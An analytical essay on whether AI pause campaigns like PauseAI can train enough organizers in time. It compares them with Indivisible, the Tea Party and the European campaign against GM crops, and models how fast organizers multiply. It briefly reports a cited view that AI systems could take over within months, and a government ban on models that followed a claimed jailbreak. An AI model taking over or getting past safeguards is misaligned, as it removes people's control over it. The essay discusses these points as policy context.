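The groups Americans started after November 2016 to oppose Donald Trump are a closer comparison for the pause campaigns, because they worked within a democracy and many of their founders had met online. Between 2,000 and 3,000 groups formed within weeks. If fast online growth produced only fragile movements, most of these groups should have disappeared by the following year.

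In *Resist, Persist, and Transform*, Gose and Skocpol followed ten of these groups in eight counties that had voted for Trump, and surveyed dozens more in Pennsylvania. Most of the groups were still active in early 2019. They typically began when people who had met in a Facebook group, or on a bus to the Women's March, called a meeting in a library or a church basement. Nearly all the groups lost some of their original leaders to exhaustion or family emergencies, and those that lasted responded by recruiting new ones and dividing up the work. A leader in North Carolina said her group ran for four months on "disgust" and then set up a ten-person committee for the long run. Friendship also helped, though when one of two friends dropped out, the other sometimes lost heart.

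Whether a group survived didn't depend on how it had started or whether it kept its ties to a national network. This is good evidence that movements that grow quickly online can last. Members did the slow work of organizing after their groups grew quickly instead of before, much as local Tea Parties had done.

The survey somewhat overstates how well the groups lasted, because leaders of groups that folded are unlikely to respond. Only one of the 84 leaders who responded in 2019 reported that an original group had closed. But of the 36 Pennsylvania groups that answered an earlier survey in 2017, only 15 answered again. The other 21 may have disbanded or simply not replied. The ten groups in the eight counties are better evidence because the researchers chose them in 2017, before anyone knew which would last.

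The best-known national body was Indivisible, which former congressional staffers built around an online guide to pressuring Congress. In a 2021 article in The American Prospect, Theda Skocpol and Caroline Tervo accuse it of neglecting the local groups that made it famous. Indivisible raised at least $35 million in three years, mostly from foundations and large donors, and spent nearly all of it on professional staff and national programs. By 2020, about 26 organizers were responsible for day-to-day contact with the 4,312 local groups Indivisible claimed, or about 166 per organizer. Skocpol and Tervo estimate that by early 2021 the national office was in regular touch with only hundreds of them.

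The two levels also wanted different things. National leaders hoped the network would endorse a progressive for president in 2020, and preferred Elizabeth Warren. When they surveyed local leaders and members in 2019, 18 percent favored an endorsement and 48 percent opposed one. Only one local group seems to have endorsed Warren, two weeks before she dropped out.

Skocpol and Tervo think that Indivisible should have given money and authority to state associations that answered to local groups. Members of Roanoke Indivisible, a local group in Virginia, replied in The American Prospect (2021) that such associations were needed, but they doubted that Indivisible could have created them in 2017, before it had any staff or reputation. Skocpol and Tervo concede that they can't prove that more groups would have survived. Gose and Skocpol found that groups lasted with or without national ties, which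 gives some reason to doubt that state associations would have kept more of them going. They might still have helped the groups influence state legislatures even if they didn't.

### The No Kings period

Indivisible's later history complicates the criticism. In 2025 it was one of the national organizations behind No Kings, a series of protests against Trump's second administration that drew millions of people. Although it was staff-heavy and had lost touch with most of its local groups, eight years later it still had the money and name recognition to mobilize people again. This kind of survival is useful in a new crisis, even if few of the original participants have stayed.

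Protest in 2025 was also steadier than before. Ash Center's *The Resistance Reaches into Trump Country* reports protests in at least a fifth of American counties for four months in a row, which never happened in Trump's first term. Where researchers had crowd counts, average participation rose from about 40 to 65 people per 10,000 residents. In counties that Trump won by at least 5 points, it rose from 2 to 7 per month. These figures measure attendance at reported events, so they can't show whether the same people kept coming or new ones replaced them.

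In *Exit, Voice, and the Purple Line*, McKenna (2026) tracked 41,625 participants in 18 American membership organizations, most of them in swing states, through 2024. About 70 percent came to one event and never returned (60 percent in another chart in her slides), and 9 percent came to five or more. These groups specialize in organizing, so a pause campaign that loses two thirds of its newcomers after one march is keeping them about as well as these groups do.

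Of people whose first event was an organizing one, such as a training session, 33 percent came back, compared with 26 percent of those who started with a mobilizing event, such as a rally. The pattern held in 12 of the 14 organizations that could be compared. However, people who choose a training session over a rally are probably keener to begin with. Even if the event caused the whole difference, a rally would produce as many returning participants as a training session if it drew 27 percent more newcomers, which most rallies could do.

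McKenna also found that organizations with more than 200 people who had attended five or more events reported statewide victories, while those with fewer than 50 had no influence on policy, whatever their turnout. This is suggestive, but large organizations tend to have more of everything, and many other groups worked for the same victories. Attending five events also doesn't make someone a leader. Her map of who recruited whom in a network of 426 participants is more informative. One woman appears to have brought in 185 of them. An organization that depends so heavily on her has the same weakness as the early PauseAI groups that did not outlast their main volunteers.

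## Whether there is time to develop leaders

A group that depends on one exceptional recruiter can train others to share her work, but this takes months or years. Campaigners who expect very powerful AI soon may doubt they have that long. They may also doubt that a pause needs an organized base, since both a government and a company have recently held back AI models without one.

### The forecasts of November 2026

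The objection that organizing is too slow became much stronger on 10 November 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its AI forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

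Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. Forecasts that change so much in three months could change again, in either direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many people remain skeptical.

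If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will take over AI research while Irreplaceable is still assembling its coalition, at least two years before the January 2030 deadline for its rules. PauseAI aims to move faster, but da Rui and Fournes, writing around June 2026, hoped to reach critical mass in two to three years, which means mid-2028 at the earliest.

However, the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so an early slowdown would give organizers more time. The same range leaves a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI still can't do all white-collar work when 2028 begins. In that case, leaders who trained in 2027 could work on that year's American elections.

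Lifland and colleagues still want the whole industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the slowdown would have to last many years, because nobody is close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Anyone who accepts both points needs a pause very soon and people who will defend it for a long time.

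### How fast organizers can multiply

PauseAI hopes to grow quickly through recursive organising, in which organizers train more organizers. Suppose a group starts with 25 organizers, a low estimate of how many leaders PauseAI has. Each trains one new organizer every half-year, and at the end of each half-year a fixed share of all organizers, including the new ones, drops out. In a second version, trainees also need help from a few experienced coaches, who together can take 20 people every half-year. These inputs are illustrative.

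| Drop out each half-year | Limit on coaching | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | None | 81 | 262 | 850 |
| 30 percent | None | 49 | 96 | 188 |
| 50 percent | None | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 percent | 20 trainees | 54 | 78 | 98 |
| 30 percent | 20 trainees | 36 | 41 | 44 |
| 50 percent | 20 trainees | 21 | 20 | 20 |

If half the organizers leave every six months, training only replaces those who left. If 10 percent leave, about four in five stay for a year, and the group grows 34-fold in three years. Limited coaching limits growth even more than a drop-out rate of 30 percent, because the number of trainees no longer rises with the number of organizers. A group that can coach 20 people at a time and loses 30 percent of its organizers every six months will never have more than about 47.

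Such limits are realistic, since PauseAI Germany relies on one full-time volunteer to help new local groups start, and most local leaders have jobs. If each organizer could train only one person a year, a group that lost 30 percent of its organizers every six months would have about 34 organizers after three years instead of 188.

PauseAI would have enough applicants at first, since about 1,200 people apply to volunteer every half-year. But to reach 850 organizers, it would have to train 472 people in the final half-year alone, or about four in ten applicants at the current rate, and most applicants probably don't want to lead.

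Obama's 2012 campaign had one leader for every 73 volunteers. At that ratio, 81 organizers could lead about 5,900 people, less than half of the 13,000 that PauseAI UK would need for its constituency visits in Britain alone. So if the forecasts for 2027 are right, training organizers in this way will not produce a mass base in time, even if hardly anyone drops out. If very powerful AI arrives around 2030, the training could produce one in time, because 850 organizers could lead about 62,000 people. But PauseAI would have to keep nearly all its organizers and find many more coaches.

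Movements sometimes grow very quickly. Waging Nonviolence (2025) gives the example of the school climate strikes, which began with one teenager and a placard. But learning to lead a protest takes much longer than copying one. Recruiting existing groups, as the nuclear freeze campaign did with churches, saves more time than relying on people to copy a protest, because those groups already have leaders.

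It also matters where the new organizers live. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's article, a potential donor pointed out that PauseAI doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies develop the most powerful AI. The commenter guessed that persuading American policymakers was three times as likely to lead to a treaty as persuading Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia replied that countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China can propose terms that neither would see as a concession. This is a reasonable hope, but the movement still needs organizers in the United States.

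### Influence without a base

A small group of well-prepared people can sometimes get results without waiting for any of this growth. ControlAI's staff persuaded 31 of the 70 legislators they talked to in a pilot campaign. PauseAI UK got 60 policymakers to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Press coverage of the letter revealed that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, though the letter may not have caused the change.

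Treaties don't always need a strong constituency. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments agreed to an international moratorium on human cloning without one. They argue that an AI pause is different because companies and governments have strong reasons to continue development. That seems right, since no large industry depended on cloning people. But the supply-chain route that PauseAI describes relies more on lobbying than on crowds.

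Employees of AI companies have influence because the companies need them. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, had 1,171 signers at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

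Employees have won a narrower demand than a pause. Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023), a study written for the debate about AI protests, describes Project Maven, in which Google helped the US military analyze drone video. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in 2018, and Google said within months that it would not renew the contract. Google could give up one contract and continue the rest of its business, whereas a pause would stop the work that AI companies exist to do.

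Access to senior officials doesn't guarantee results. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, August 2026) reported that a draft executive order on self-regulation by frontier AI developers had circulated in the White House and then stalled.

### The Fable ban

In another comment on da Rui and Fournes's article, a PauseAI supporter doubted that policymakers need public pressure before they act. The commenter cited the "Fable ban" as a counterexample, since no visible constituency had demanded it.

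Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers.

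Officials told Axios they acted after a claim that someone had jailbroken Mythos, or got around its safeguards, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's latest AI model 'Fable' was so powerful the US government banned the world from it*. They wanted the models locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defenses, which might take only weeks. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic responded that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could do the same things.

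eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that Anthropic soon sent people to Washington to get the order reversed or narrowed, and that dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a letter against it. Experts on export controls disputed the government's legal authority. Fable later returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model.

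A government can therefore end worldwide access to a leading model in three days without pressure from protesters. But the order restricted who could use two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from developing better ones. An AI pause would instead stop companies from building more capable models while leaving people free to use existing ones.

Fournes conceded that policymakers may sometimes act without public pressure, but he argued that their present incentives don't lead them toward a binding, lasting and international pause. He added that if a leader imposes a policy overnight with no constituency behind it, the next leader can cancel it just as quickly. In this case the ban was cancelled under the same president. The company and the experts who opposed it had strong reasons to lobby, and no organized public was defending it. PauseAI probably wouldn't have organized one, because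 Schmidt, its German co-leader, said that it would not have wanted to ask for this particular ban.

The reply is convincing for executive orders but less so for treaties. Da Rui and Fournes want a treaty with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it, which would give governments some reason to comply even if public interest faded. An organized base doesn't guarantee that a policy will last either, since Congress cut back the climate law that Sunrise had campaigned for. Still, a base makes it riskier for politicians to abandon a policy. A government could start a pause quickly for its own reasons, and campaigners could then use that time to train people to defend it.

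### Anthropic's delay

Companies can also slow themselves down. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He made the announcement in a sequel to his September essay on slowing down (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that the model's aims and behavior match what people intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

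Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland is less impressed. His group used a model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, even if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Two months is a third of one round of training in the table above, so the waiting period would give organizers very little extra time.

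Anthropic's position also differs from that of the pause campaigns. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that in June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. But Amodei still considers an actual pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The public alarm of September may have made the delay easier for him to announce, but his stated reasons don't suggest that protesters caused it. Anthropic can also end the delay at any time.

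### What happened with genetically modified crops

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement must already be in place when a crisis creates an opening. The Tea Party is evidence that this claim is too strong, because its supporters formed many of their local groups after their first rallies. But they had a year and a half before the next congressional election, whereas a government might decide within weeks how to respond to an AI disaster.

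The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe fits their argument better. Harrison chose it because campaigners faced powerful companies and won restrictions even though the crops had caused no clear disaster. Activist groups had been questioning the technology since the 1980s, when most people had never heard of it. GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, just as mad cow disease was making people afraid of their food, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep followed in February 1997. Newspapers grew more hostile to GM food, though neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with it. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

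Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth and others pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients, and the major chains had done so by spring 1999. That June, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which began an unofficial moratorium across the European Union. Harrison found no protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, but the campaigners had organizations that had existed for years and a coalition that included farmers, consumer groups and religious groups. Green parties and other allies also held power in many countries.

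This supports the case for organizing early, but not the claim that campaigns need huge crowds. It also shows that success can take years, since the moratorium began 39 months after the events of March 1996. If the warnings of September 2026 play a similar role for AI, the same interval would end in December 2029. That is in time for Irreplaceable's deadline, but far too late if the forecasts for 2027 are correct.

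In some ways an AI pause is harder to win than restrictions on GM crops. European governments could restrict the crops without a treaty. By 2018 GM crops covered more than 70 million hectares in the United States and hardly any land in Europe. European shoppers who wanted to avoid GM food could count that as a victory, but a pause that left American companies free to continue would not protect Europeans from a dangerous AI system. Supermarkets also had to please customers from week to week, whereas Harrison notes that AI companies were not building their models for quick profits.

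In 2023 Harrison thought that protesters were unlikely to win an American pause within a few years, mainly because they lacked allies in power. They now have at least two allies in Congress, Sanders and Casar, but no government has taken up their demand. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten more hours on the lessons for AI. For *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Harrison researched other technologies for two to four hours each, so those comparisons are even more tentative.

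### Growing too fast

A movement that hurries may turn AI into a partisan issue. This would especially hurt the chances of a treaty, because ratification requires two thirds of the US Senate and neither party has that many seats. A majority of Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, so a campaign could plausibly appeal to both parties. But the fastest way to recruit is through groups that are already organized, and several of Irreplaceable's partners, such as the Women's March and Sunrise, are firmly on the left. The nuclear freeze campaign reduced this problem by working with Catholic bishops. Pause campaigners could find similar allies, since some conservative groups have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

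Da Rui and Fournes try to avoid partisan alliances and general hostility to technology. They think that a reputation for opposing progress would be slow to undo and that an association with violence could be catastrophic. But campaigners wouldn't keep AI out of party politics by doing nothing. Jackson and colleagues expect AI to affect far more people directly through jobs than through data centers, and other groups will organize those people if pause campaigners don't.

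A movement can also win a law that ends up serving the industry. One commenter relayed a worry that companies would co-opt a large popular movement, and other readers discussed the Interstate Commerce Commission as an example. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate the railroads, and critics later accused it of protecting them. The commenter feared AI rules that would entrench the leading companies or leave China alone in the lead. Another reader replied that this could happen to any attempt at regulation, with or without a movement behind it. The first commenter thought private negotiation might be somewhat safer, but still supported campaigning for a pause.

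The railroad example supports organizing as much as it counts against it. A regulator is easier to capture when the public stops paying attention, and the people on an email list that helped pass a law won't read the regulations five years later. Trained local leaders might read them, or at least notice when somebody else warns of a problem. Da Rui, replying to the commenter, also wanted members to be ready for companies to claim they were already doing what the movement asked.

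Rapid growth makes such members scarcer. In the example without a limit on coaching, half of the organizers at any time finished training in the past six months, and three quarters in the past year. With a limit of 20 trainees and a drop-out rate of 10 percent, only about a third of the organizers would be that new after three years, but there would be 98 of them instead of 850. PauseAI could have its more experienced people judge proposed laws, but newcomers would then get less of the responsibility that turns members into leaders.
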